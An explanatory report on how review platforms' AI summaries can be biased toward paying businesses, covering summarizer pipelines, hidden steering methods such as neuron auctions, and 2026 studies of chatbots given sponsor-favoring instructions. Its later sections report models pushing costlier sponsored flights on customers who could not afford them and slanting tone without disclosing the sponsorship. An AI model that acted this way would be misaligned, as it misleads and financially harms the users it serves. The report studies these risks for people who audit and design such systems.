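# Conflicts of interest when a platform's AI summarizes the businesses that pay it

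## Who pays, who reads and what the summarizer does

Many online platforms condense customer reviews into a short paragraph using language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Many of these platforms earn their money from the businesses being reviewed. This is a conflict of interest because people rely on the platform for a fair summary, while the platform has a financial reason to make it flattering.

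A traveler choosing a hotel on Booking.com is in this position. A Booking.com executive told the travel trade publication PhocusWire that the site creates AI summaries for properties with at least 15 written reviews from the past three years, and that the summaries cover both positive and negative themes. If the traveler reads the summary and books a room, the hotel owes Booking.com a commission once the stay is over, according to the company's *How we work* (2025). Members of its Preferred Partner Program pay a higher commission.

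Booking.com is the *deployer* here, the company that puts an AI system in front of users and decides its instructions, inputs and release. A deployer need not have built the model. Booking.com built its AI Trip Planner, a travel-planning assistant, on technology from OpenAI. *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews* (Varuni G. and Raja H., 2024) describes how Tripadvisor's engineers used GPT-4, also from OpenAI, to write hotel summaries. The hotel is the *client*, a business that pays the deployer and also appears in the deployer's AI output. The traveler is the *reader*, who uses the summary to decide and usually pays nothing for it. The *summarizer* is the whole system, including the language model, that selects source texts, condenses them and displays the result.

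Clients also have an interest in the summary, and some deployers sell it to them on that basis. Trusted Shops, which runs a review service for online shops, tells shop owners on its *Smart Product Reviews* page that most customers do not read all the reviews, so a summary gives customers the main points without the effort.

### How the money reaches the deployer

Commission per sale is the largest financial link between platforms and the businesses they list in online travel. Booking Holdings' *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that Booking.com's parent company files with the US securities regulator, puts revenue at $26.9 billion, substantially all of it from travel reservation services. The platform earns commission when a summary persuades a hesitant reader to book a hotel, but also when it sends the reader to a better hotel on the same site, so commission alone is a weak motive for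 flattering any particular hotel. Differences in commission rates are a stronger motive. Booking.com displays only properties that have a contract with it, so every hotel on the site is a client, but the amount each pays varies.

A listing fee is a flat charge that a business pays to appear on a platform, whether or not anyone buys from it. The deployer earns this fee by keeping businesses listed, so it worries about losing them.

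Subscriptions are similar, but the client pays for tools or features rather than for the listing itself. Trustpilot, a review site for all kinds of businesses, describes its model as business-to-business subscription in its *Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) and reports revenue of $261.1 million for the year.

Yelp, which hosts reviews of local businesses, gets most of its revenue from advertising. It averaged 509,000 paying advertising locations a month in the third quarter of 2026 and had net revenue of $371 million for the quarter (Yelp, 2026). Unlike Booking.com, Yelp also lists businesses that pay it nothing, so payers and non-payers appear together under the same system.

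The last link arises when a deployer sells a separate service to the firm it describes. This link is the easiest to overlook because the payment has nothing to do with the page the reader sees. OpenTable, another Booking Holdings brand, takes restaurant reservations from diners and also charges restaurants subscription fees for management services. A restaurant that dislikes its description on such a site could switch to another software provider.

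### From reviews to a paragraph

Several companies have published accounts of how their summarizers work. The steps are much the same, though their order varies a little.

Platforms differ in which reviews they give the summarizer. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at Wayfair, the online furniture retailer. Wayfair waits until a product has 10 reviews and gives the model at most 200. If there are more, it draws a random sample, weighted so that common opinions stay common. The design also lets the company sample by business criteria, such as favoring recent reviews or verified buyers. Tripadvisor uses the past 12 months of reviews. Trusted Shops requires at least 20 reviews and analyzes up to 100. Apple, whose App Store has carried summaries since 2025, first filters out spam, profanity and fraud.

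The next step is to extract common themes. At Wayfair, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads each review separately and lists up to five aspects of the product, such as comfort or assembly. A second pass merges rare or overly specific terms into broader ones, so "value for money" becomes "price". In the dataset that Boytsov and colleagues released, this merging cut 178,054 distinct aspects to 19,014. The system then keeps the five most frequent aspects for each product. Tripadvisor instead chose its attributes in advance, surveying 6,000 users about what they value in a review and then fixing a list that included cleanliness and location. It trained classifiers to find sentences about each attribute.

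Selection at this stage depends mostly on how often reviewers mention a topic. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) reconstructs Amazon's method from company statements. According to this reconstruction, the summarizer uses only the reviews that mention the most popular keywords. It therefore gives no weight to a reviewer who raises something unusual, whereas an average star rating counts every review equally.

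Scoring sentiment means deciding whether people liked each theme. Wayfair's model labels every aspect positive, mixed or negative as it processes the reviews. Amazon's system codes each mention of a keyword as positive or negative and combines them into one overall verdict. Tripadvisor shows a single word for the majority view, such as "Immaculate" next to "Cleanliness". Apple adds a check that the points it selects are consistent with the app's overall rating, which guards against an unrepresentative selection but pulls the text toward the average.

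After the material is selected, a model writes the paragraph from it, following the deployer's instructions on length and style. Such standing instructions are called a *system prompt*, and the reader normally never sees them. The summaries are short, at 300 to 500 characters for Wayfair and 100 to 300 characters (roughly 15 to 50 words) for Apple. Apple trained its writing model on summaries by human experts, then on pairs of texts consisting of the model's first attempt and a human editor's correction. Wording matters as much as selection. Wayfair's sample summary of a blender mentions that some buyers find it loud, but in a subordinate clause, and the sentence ends by calling the quality and durability well worth the money.

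Display is the last step, and it involves several decisions. Wayfair puts the summary above the reviews, with clickable aspects that filter them, and regenerates it when new reviews reach 10% of the existing number. Google shows no summary on Maps if it cannot find a consistent theme. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, gives CarMax and Newegg as examples of sites whose summaries include only praise, and Apple and Amazon as examples of sites whose summaries include both praise and criticism.

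The accounts from Wayfair, Apple and Tripadvisor do not list payment by the business as an input at any step. They do show that a deployer controls many settings, from the age of the reviews to the choice of adjective. Changing any of these could make a summary more favorable without altering the reviews.

### Telling client bias from other causes

*Client bias* means a summary more favorable than its sources warrant because its subject pays the deployer. If several recent guests complain of mold in a hotel's bathrooms and a booking site's summary doesn't mention it, the summary is too favorable. This is client bias only if the omission happened because the hotel pays the site, and it could have other causes.

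A flaw in a summary could be an honest error. In a study by Boytsov and colleagues, trained annotators compared 341 Wayfair summaries with the underlying reviews and found no error in 285 of them (84%). The most common fault in the rest was omission, with 21 summaries leaving out one aspect of the product and six leaving out more than one. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and found a higher rate of problems, with summaries changing the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models tested.

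Errors of this kind don't necessarily help the business. An earlier version of the same work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four older and mostly small models, each summarizing 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. The most frequent change was from positive to neutral. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 7.9% of summaries were kinder than the original text and 8.1% were harsher, so the shifts nearly cancelled out. The models are out of date and the figures will have changed, but the result gives a reason to be suspicious when a deployer's mistakes all favor its clients.

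The summary could also omit the mold because the hotel manipulated the sources, most simply by buying fake reviews that drown out the real ones. Tripadvisor says it rejected or removed more than 2.7 million fraudulent reviews in 2024, according to PhocusWire, and Yelp (2026) reported that its software filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-generated reviews in 2025. Booking.com accepts reviews only from people who booked through it, which makes faking them more expensive. Summaries can make the problem worse because fake reviews resemble one another, which creates the common themes a summarizer picks out, as Zhai and Ching found on Amazon. The business is then deceiving both the deployer and the reader. But if the deployer polices paying businesses less strictly than others, fake reviews become a source of client bias.

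*Sponsored placement* is a paid position or a labeled advertisement, as distinct from text presented as neutral. On Booking.com, an "Ad" badge marks a property that has paid to appear where it does. The hotel with the moldy bathrooms could buy the top slot while its summary described the mold accurately, and readers would be fairly warned about both the payment and the mold. The distinction is less clear in the ordinary ranking, which the amount of commission a hotel pays can also influence. *How we work* discloses this on a general information page, not beside each hotel. Its section on accommodations covers ranking, reviews and star ratings in some detail but doesn't mention AI summaries. Readers therefore can't learn from it whether commission affects the summaries, though the omission isn't evidence that it does.

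The summary shows client bias only if it omits the mold because the hotel pays, and an honest error may have produced the same words. If a deployer shows positive-only summaries for every business, paying or not, comparing clients with non-clients on its site would reveal no difference, even though the summaries are more favorable than their sources and revenue may well be the reason.

### Why a summary is a sensitive place for a conflict

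The selling point of an AI summary is that it takes the place of reading reviews. In its press release *Booking.com Enhances Travel Planning with New AI-Powered Features for Easier, Smarter Decisions* (2024), Booking.com promised key insights about a property without the need to browse numerous reviews. Tripadvisor told the consumer organization Which? (2026) that its summaries are "not intended to replace individual reviews", though it places them at the top of the page. How people use the summaries is only partly known. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, ran a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com and found that AI summaries raised purchase rates and shifted users from detailed reviews toward looking at more hotels. So the reviews remain available, but fewer people use them to check the summary.

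Summaries can increase sales, so the deployer has a stake in what they say even before any client asks for a favor. In a three-week test at Wayfair in March 2025 covering 493,208 products, adding summaries and clickable aspects raised the rate at which visits ended in a purchase by 0.5%. Alessa and colleagues found a much larger effect, with people 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's account of the study, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, attributes this to positive framing in the summaries.

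The experiment by Choi and colleagues comes closer to the temptation a deployer faces. They randomly assigned 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform to see no summary, a balanced one or a positive-only one, with various labels. Among summaries with no label about who wrote them, the positive-only version drew more requests for dealer appointments than the balanced version. The difference in purchases was too small to distinguish from chance. A platform that charges for inquiries could therefore earn more by leaving out a car's weaknesses, even without an increase in sales.

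Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements, because a business or a reader can quote a false statement, check it against the facts and demand a correction. An omission isn't suspicious in itself, since a system that compresses 200 reviews into 500 characters must leave out nearly everything, and the deployer can say of any missing complaint that too few people raised it. Tripadvisor gave this explanation to Pasola (2026), a travel writer at Which?, saying that serious but relatively rare problems may not register as a dominant theme. That may be true, but a deployer protecting its clients could say the same, and a reader looking at one summary can't tell which is the case.

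Credit rating agencies are the best-studied case of evaluators paid by the businesses they evaluate. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, and investors rely on the grade, but the borrower usually pays the fee. Researchers can check the agencies' honesty by comparing grades with later defaults, but they have no such check for hotel summaries.

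## How a client's payments can change a summary

A client's payments can affect a summary through the system prompt, the choice and weighting of reviews, changes to the model, tests that keep whichever version sells best, rules for hiding a summary, and the corrections staff make after a client complains. These routes differ in who controls them and what evidence they leave. Most can bias a summary even if nobody at the company wants that.

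### The system prompt

The most direct way for a platform to favor paying businesses is to write the preference into the system prompt. It could instruct the model to describe members of a partner program warmly, or to mention no more than one criticism of them. A product manager or engineer can add such a line in minutes, and it then applies to every new summary, though how closely models follow it has to be tested. The wording remains in the deployer's files, usually with a date and the name of whoever changed it, and an investigator who obtains it can understand it without technical training.

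An instruction to the AI can favor paying clients without mentioning payment. "Keep the tone constructive" applies to every business on a site, so where every listed business pays, as on Booking.com, it favors all the clients. By contrast, the director of product at GetYourGuide, a marketplace for tours and activities, told PhocusWire that each of its summaries includes the most common piece of constructive feedback.

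Payment could also buy a degree of promotion. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, model a chatbot that recommends restaurants in a food court. Each restaurant has a strength level from 0, which excludes it from the answer, to 4, which brings in heavily promotional language. The platform looks for the combination of levels that maximizes

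W = w_A·V_A + w_B·V_B + w_U·V_U,

where the V terms are the values of the answer to restaurant A, restaurant B and the user, and the platform chooses the weights w. With equal weights, the best combination was level 2 for both restaurants. When the user's weight fell to 0.2, it was level 4 for both. In one answer from the study, a user who asked for a healthy lunch read that QuickBite, a fast-food restaurant, was an ideal choice for nutrition, because the settings promoted QuickBite and excluded its Thai rival. Language models stood in for both the users and the advertisers, so the scores are a poor guide to real diners. The formula does make the platform's decision explicit, because the tone of the answer depends on how much the platform chooses to care about the user.

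### Which reviews count, and for how much

Data engineers and product managers set the age limit for reviews, the size of the sample, the strictness of the fraud filter and the rule that picks out themes. A deployer could choose different settings for different clients. For example, a three-year age limit favors a hotel that has recently gotten worse, while a shorter limit favors one that has just renovated. If each client got the age limit that suited it, every summary would be faithful to the reviews it used but still too favorable. The settings remain in the deployer's code, and outsiders can check the summary against the reviews where those are public.

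A rule that treats every business alike can also hide serious complaints. In 2026 Which? compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries with recent guest reviews of the same hotels. Its main example was the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star all-inclusive resort in Cape Verde. Tripadvisor's summary praised the spacious rooms, friendly staff and diverse restaurants, and called the cleanliness "spotless". When Which? checked the reviews in March, it found 102 mentions of food poisoning, though it points out that this doesn't necessarily mean 102 guests had it. But of the 32 one- and two-star reviews that appeared between December 2025 and April 2026, 14 reported that at least one person in the party had fallen seriously ill. The hotel company, RIU, told Which? that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside consultancies certify them.

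Tripadvisor's summary of Kaia Coracesium, a hotel in Turkey, greatly understated some complaints. Several guests described repeated sexual harassment by male staff, but the summary called the service "friendly" and added that a few guests had noted "lapses".

Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation. It told Which? that its system treats reviews equally whatever their star rating, highlights what reviewers mention most often, and does not deliberately favor older or more positive reviews or suppress specific comments. If the system works this way, a summary may omit a few reports of illness but prominently feature "great location" because a large share of guests mention it. The company updates the summaries monthly and said it automatically suppresses them for any listing with travelers' warnings about serious safety incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault". It added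 that readers can click through to the quotes behind each part of a summary, and that its AI tools had not hidden any reviews.

The investigation does not show that payment caused these omissions. Which? reported on a handful of hotels with alarming reviews. It did not compare paying hotels with non-paying ones or claim that money had influenced the text. A rule that ranks themes by frequency would leave out rare but serious complaints about any hotel, whether or not it pays. Which? found that Google's overview of the same resort included a warning of "potential for illness", so a summarizer can include such complaints, although Google may have drawn on other reviews or web pages. Counting mentions without regard to severity benefits hotels, including any that pay Tripadvisor, but it is also the simplest rule to build.

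The same kind of rule benefits businesses that buy fake reviews, as Zhai and Ching found in their January 2026 study of Amazon. Paid reviewers tend to praise general merits instead of describing a particular experience as genuine buyers do, so fake reviews share more themes. Fake reviews are also longer, which makes each one more likely to mention a common theme. In an archive of reviews that earlier researchers had linked to known buyers and writers of fakes, the fake reviews averaged 61 words and the authentic ones 45. Half of the fakes mentioned a common keyword, compared with 42% of the authentic reviews. Amazon's summary leaves out reviews without a common keyword, so fakes count for more in the summary than in the average star rating.

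Nobody can be sure which of Amazon's current reviews are fake, so Zhai and Ching used proxies. They treated products sold by Amazon itself as having few fake reviews, because earlier research had found that Amazon almost never manipulates reviews. They treated products as having many if RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews, graded them C or lower. They used a third proxy, the archive of known fakes, to study the wording of reviews.

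The main dataset covered 16,921 products. Zhai and Ching had a language model estimate the star rating that each summary paragraph implied, then compared products with similar ratings on the same page of search results. Summaries of Amazon-sold products were about 0.07 stars less favorable than those of other products. Among products from outside sellers, the suspicious ones had summaries about 0.1 stars more favorable than the rest. These gaps are small but not trivial, since half of the products had average ratings between 4.3 and 4.6. The gap between Amazon-sold and other products disappeared for products priced above $100. That supports the explanation, because sellers typically refund the fake reviewer's purchase, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products.

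Sales shifted in the same direction. After Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by around 20% relative to other products, and those of Amazon-sold products worsened by around 10% relative to products from outside sellers. This result is less certain than the one on sentiment because the price check doesn't work for sales. An expensive product can lose customers when a cheaper rival's summary becomes more flattering.

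The losses of Amazon-sold products are evidence against the idea that Amazon tunes the summaries to promote its own goods. Amazon could still have another commercial motive, since it also earns fees from outside sellers. But Zhai and Ching's explanation doesn't require a motive. They warn that making the current method more accurate would make the bias worse.

### Changes inside the model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, adjusting the numerical weights that determine its output. Apple trained its summarizer on editors' corrections. If a company did the same and its editors tended to soften criticism of familiar advertisers, the model would learn to soften it too, without anyone writing an instruction. The people who choose and edit the examples determine the result, perhaps without realizing it. An investigator could use the training examples as evidence if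 the company kept them, but would have to find a tendency across thousands of edits.

A deployer can also intervene while the model generates text, without changing its weights. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assign each candidate a probability. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for inserting advertisements into chatbot answers by raising the probability of tokens that belong to a sponsored brand name. The method multiplies the odds of such a token by e^b, where b is the strength of the push, so b = 0.7 roughly doubles them. The push begins only after the model has started to produce the brand name, and then fades. In principle, a deployer could use the same technique on adjectives, making "spotless" more likely than "clean" in a client's summary.

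Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose selling influence over the model's internal activity. A neuron in a language model is a unit whose activity is a number that the model recomputes for each token. To find the neurons linked to a hotel brand such as Hyatt, the researchers give the model fill-in-the-blank sentences to which "Hyatt" is the answer, and estimate how much each neuron raises the probability of that name. They then subtract the neuron's average effect on competing brands, so that a neuron associated with hotels in general gets a low score. While the model writes its answer, the platform amplifies the k highest-scoring neurons:

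h̃ᵢ = λhᵢ if neuron i is among the top k, and h̃ᵢ = hᵢ otherwise.

Here hᵢ is the neuron's normal activity, h̃ᵢ is its activity after the change, and λ is the amplification factor. A further step scales the layer's overall activity back to its original size, because otherwise the output can become repetitive or unstable. The prompt doesn't change.

Advertisers bid to have more neurons amplified (a larger k). The platform offers each advertiser a menu of neuron counts and prices, and the prices depend on rivals' bids. The advertiser chooses the option with the largest gain, which is the value it places on a click multiplied by the expected click rate, minus the price. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. With no payment, the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. Amplifying 200 neurons, at a price of 0.372 on the study's scale, adds detail and a link to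 its website. Amplifying 700, at 0.419, moves the Red Cross much nearer the top.

The team tested amplification on three small open models with 100 pairs of brands and found that amplifying more neurons consistently produced more mentions. They chose an amplification factor of λ = 2 because factors up to 1.5 had little effect and a factor of 3 often reduced the answer to repeated brand names.

Evidence of a neuron auction would be in the software that runs the model, the ranked lists of neurons, and the records of bids and payments. An investigator would find no written instruction in the system prompt and nothing unusual in the stored weights. Liu and colleagues note that laypeople can understand steering by prompt more easily than steering by internal features. No platform is known to have deployed neuron auctions, though an outsider would have little chance of noticing one. Yun and colleagues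 studied brand mentions in chatbot answers, so it is an open question whether the method could make a review summary more favorable without obvious damage to the text.

Ads can also be kept separate from an AI's answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, proposes generating the answer without regard to advertisers and then inserting fixed, labeled ads between its passages. The answer's sentences and their order stay the same. One reason it gives is that people can find it hard to recognize ads that a model has blended into an answer. On a hotel page, this design would amount to sponsored placement and leave the summary unchanged.

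### Keeping the version that sells

Online companies often test two versions of a feature on different visitors and keep the one that performs better. These tests can make summaries more favorable even if everyone involved is unbiased.

A hypothetical booking site has two teams. The writing team drafts a new version of the summarizer for each round of testing, and each draft is equally likely to be harsher or kinder than the current version. The testing team shows each version to a million visitors and keeps whichever yields more bookings, without looking at the tone. Tone here means the percentage of judgments that are favorable, and it is 70 for both the reviews and the first version's summaries. The first version yields 50,000 bookings per million visitors, and each extra point of tone adds 200.

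| Round | Tone of current version | Tone of new version | Bookings, current | Bookings, new | Tone of the version kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 66 | 50,000 | 49,200 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 74 | 50,000 | 50,800 | 74 |
| 3 | 74 | 71 | 50,800 | 50,200 | 74 |
| 4 | 74 | 79 | 50,800 | 51,800 | 79 |
| 5 | 79 | 74 | 51,800 | 50,800 | 79 |
| 6 | 79 | 82 | 51,800 | 52,400 | 82 |

The drafts changed the tone by −4, +4, −3, +5, −5 and +3 points, which add up to zero. The site kept only the three that led to more sales (+4, +5 and +3), so after six rounds the summary's tone is 82 while the reviews are still at 70. The 12-point difference between the summary and its sources is the *tone gap*.

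Real tests are noisier than this. If each draft is equally likely to be d points kinder or d points harsher, and the kinder version wins with probability p, the tone rises by an average of d × (p − ½) per round. With d = 4 and a test that always picks the version that sells better, the tone rises two points a round. If tone had only a quarter of the assumed effect on bookings, the harsher version would win about 26% of the time by chance, but the tone would still rise about one point a round. The drift stops if tone doesn't affect bookings, and reverses if harsher summaries sell better.

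The evidence that kinder summaries sell better is mixed. In the car-sales experiment by Choi and colleagues, positive-only summaries brought more inquiries but no clear rise in purchases. Flattering summaries may also do harm later. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier but leave guests less satisfied* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of Ctrip, an online travel agency that introduced AI summaries in different cities at different times. After the summaries appeared, hotel ratings fell and became more varied, compared with ratings in cities that didn't have the feature yet. In a separate randomized experiment, positively slanted summaries raised people's expectations of their trip, which could explain why guests were disappointed. The researchers did not measure bookings, so their study doesn't show whether kinder summaries sell more. But a test that counts only bookings would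 miss guests' disappointment, which comes after the stay.

In the invented example, the tone becomes more positive for every hotel, regardless of commission. Hotels that pay more would benefit if the testing team counted commission instead of bookings. Suppose some hotels pay 15% and others 20%, and a new version gives more space to swimming pools, which are more common at the 20% hotels. If this moves 100 bookings of $200 each from the 15% hotels to the 20% hotels, total bookings stay the same but the commission on them rises from $3,000 to $4,000. The new version therefore wins the test, and the person who wrote it may never learn that it won by moving bookings to hotels that pay more.

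The product managers who choose what to count therefore influence a summary's tone without setting it directly. The test records would contain each version and its sales figures, but no instruction to flatter anyone. Someone would have to go back and score the tone of the old versions to notice the change.

### When no summary appears

Deployers often show a summary only when the reviews meet certain conditions, such as a minimum number or a consistent theme. These conditions are reasonable, since a summary of three reviews would be unreliable, but they can also remove negative summaries. Suppose a site has accurate summaries for 100 hotels, 80 with a tone score of 75 and 20 with a score of 40, for an average of 68. If the site hides the 20 harsh summaries because they fail a test for consistent themes, the average of those on display rises to 75. Each remaining summary still matches its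 reviews, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Tripadvisor's rule about serious safety incidents shows how hard it is to judge such a cutoff. A cheerful summary above reports of a death would mislead readers, and Tripadvisor argues that hiding the summary helps keep the warnings visible. But for the hotel, having no summary is probably better than having one that opens with a warning. It also matters which incidents the rule covers. The Riu Palace still had its summary when Which? looked, although many guests had reported going to hospital. Tripadvisor's examples of serious incidents don't include illness.

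Rules about when to update a summary have a similar effect. Under Wayfair's 10% rule, a product with 2,000 reviews keeps its old summary until 200 more arrive, even if most of the new ones report the same fault.

Product and safety staff usually choose the cutoffs that determine whether a business gets a summary, and they could relax or tighten them for clients. The settings stay in the deployer's systems, but outsiders have no wording to examine when a summary is missing. They can still list the businesses without summaries and check whether clients are overrepresented among them.

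### Corrections after complaints

Businesses and members of the public can use Google's "Report this summary" button to have an analyst review the text. Booking.com staff adjust the algorithm if they see more "not helpful" feedback, according to PhocusWire. Neither procedure gives paying businesses formal priority, but businesses are more likely to complain than readers. A hotel owner knows the property and has only one summary to watch, while a traveler who booked because the summary left out a problem may never connect the bad stay with the summary.

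Suppose a site's summaries contain 100 errors that make hotels look worse than their reviews do and 100 that make them look better. Hotels report 60 of the harsh errors, readers report 5 of the flattering ones, and an analyst corrects all 65. That leaves 40 harsh errors and 95 flattering ones. The analyst made the right decision every time, but the summaries as a whole have become too favorable.

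Payment could add to this imbalance if clients can call an account manager while other businesses have to fill in a web form. Passing on a client's complaint is an ordinary part of an account manager's job. An analyst who knows that a large client may leave also has a reason to settle doubtful cases in its favor. Emails, support tickets and earlier versions of the summary would show much of this, including which client asked, what it requested and what changed, but a phone call may leave no record.

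Outside pressure sometimes counters pressure from paying clients. After Which? sent Tripadvisor examples of its chatbot using reviews that did not match the hotel in question, the company said it was looking into them. But hotel owners can check their own summaries all year, more often than journalists, who check a few hotels once.

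## How language models behave when told whom to favor

In 2026, several research teams tested whether models follow instructions to favor paying businesses by telling the models which companies were sponsors or showing them an ad. In most of these tests, the model recommended a flight or a drug to someone. A summary describes a single business, so the results only partly apply to summaries. The most relevant results concern how warmly models described a sponsor and what they left out.

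### A sponsored flight at twice the price

The broadest test, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gave 23 models the role of travel assistant on a flight-booking website. The models belong to seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The figures here come from the April 2026 version of the paper.

The system prompt named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors and instructed the model to favor them, using one of three wordings. In one, company guidelines "recommend that you favour" the sponsors' flights. Another instructed the model to try to guide customers toward buying them. None of the wordings ruled out other recommendations or specified whether to tell the customer about the sponsorship. The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model received two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight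 cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699.

Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive sponsored flight 83% of the time. Most models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off, such as neurosurgeons or senior attorneys, than to those who seemed poorer, such as warehouse workers or single parents. Even for the poorer customers, eight of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Only Gemini 3 Pro (0%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) stayed below 30%. The three wordings of the instruction produced no significant difference, so the models were probably not reacting to one particular phrase.

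The customer descriptions differed in more than income. The well-off customers were flying to a concert, a retreat or a vacation, while the poorer ones had a problem with a landlord or a sick relative, so some of the gap could reflect the reason for the trip. The gap matters little for an ordinary hotel summary, because every reader sees the same text, but it would matter if a deployer personalized the summaries.

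Wu and colleagues tested whether having models reason in writing before they answer protected customers. Reasoning raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to well-off customers by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer customers fell by an average of 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5, so the true average change could be zero. The fall was clear in a few models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

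Within the Claude and Gemini families, the more capable models treated customers much better than the weaker ones did, but in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, the more capable models treated them worse.

The researchers also tried to correct the behavior by adding a sentence to the system prompt that told the model to act only in the customer's interest, only in the website's interest, or equally in both. Most models moved in the expected direction, though many stopped well short of putting the customer first. In all but one case, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended sponsored options much more frequently whichever sentence they received, and their rate often passed 90% even when the sentence told them to consider only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5, without extended reasoning, recommended the sponsor much less with all three sentences. A deployer that writes "put the reader first"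 into its system prompt would have to test whether the sentence helps.

### What the customer can afford and what the site earns

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn on a sponsored ticket (1%, 10% or 20%). They estimated how much weight each model gave to the customer and to the website.

They define the value to the customer of buying a ticket as

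U_user = V − c/w,

where V is what the trip is worth to the customer, c is the price and w is the customer's total wealth. Dividing by wealth makes the same price a heavier burden for a poorer person. The value to the company is

U_company = B + r·c,

where B is the basic profit on any ticket and r is the commission rate. The researchers assume that V and B are the same for both flights, so these terms cancel in a comparison, and that only the sponsored flight earns a commission. This leaves

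ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·(c_n − c_s)/w + γ·r·c_s.

Here p is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, c_s is that flight's price, and c_n is the other flight's price. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when the model is equally likely to recommend either flight. On the right, α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, apart from the effects of the customer's extra cost and the commission. β is the model's sensitivity to that extra cost, and γ is its sensitivity to the commission.

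If the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other $600, the extra $750 makes the middle term −0.15β for a customer with $5,000 and −0.015β for a customer with $50,000. A 10% commission makes the last term 135γ. Because these quantities are on very different scales, the researchers divided each by its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) before fitting the model.

For Gemini 3 Pro, easing the customer's burden by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 13 (β = 2.57), while raising the commission by one standard deviation changed almost nothing (γ = 0.01). For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the same changes multiplied the odds by about 2.2 (β = 0.81) and 1.4 (γ = 0.35). Most models responded to the customer's finances, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. Some models already recommended the sponsor nearly every time, so a higher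 commission could have little effect.

The published values of α run from 0 to 1 and appear to be probabilities, although the formula calls for log-odds. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, has an α of 1.00. As log-odds, that would mean it recommended the sponsor about 73% of the time, but the accompanying fit statistics make sense only if it did so almost every time.

A high β doesn't prove that a model is acting in the customer's interest either. A salesperson working only for the airline would also avoid offering a ticket that the customer can't pay for. When customers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the expensive, sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When customers couldn't afford either flight, the figure was 31.5%, although buying the sponsored ticket would have put them deeper in debt.

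The models' weak response to commission is mildly reassuring for a site that charges its clients different rates, since telling a model that one hotel pays 20% and another 15% may have little effect alone. But the site could still instruct the model to describe the higher-paying hotels more warmly, and the models' response to the sponsorship instruction suggests that many would comply.

### True facts, warmer words and no mention of the sponsor

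In the second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper, non-sponsored flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsor's flight anyway. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94% of the time. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or classifies another model's output, then checked how the reply described the two flights.

The researchers found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers in any model's replies. The favoritism was in the tone and in what the replies left out, so a check for factual errors would have missed it.

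Because the sponsors were chosen at random, a fair assistant should describe the sponsored flight more favorably at most half the time, and less often once it considers the price. The results below are for models that reasoned before answering and count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. The first figure in each pair is for poorer customers and the second is for well-off ones.

| Model | Described the sponsor more favorably | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Hid the price |
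|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93% / 97% | 38% / 35% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 55% / 77% | 61% / 76% | 29% / 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18% / 43% | 84% / 81% | 0% / 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3% / 34% | 74% / 65% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 never described the sponsor more favorably, but it also never told the customer that the airline was a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast almost always described the sponsor more favorably, but it was the most open of the five models about the sponsorship. A deployer that tested only for disclosure would therefore choose Grok, even though its descriptions were the most slanted.

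Across all models and conditions, replies omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Older or weaker models accounted for most of the missing prices. Wu and colleagues suggest that hiding the sponsorship could count as deception under US consumer rules. On a hotel page, the missing disclosure would be the easier fault to fix because the deployer can print a label itself, though a label wouldn't correct the tone.

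The third experiment used a weaker instruction, which was to promote certain sponsors when the models believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". One group of customers wanted help with a math problem that the models could solve, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Every model attempted the problem. Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned a sponsor in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

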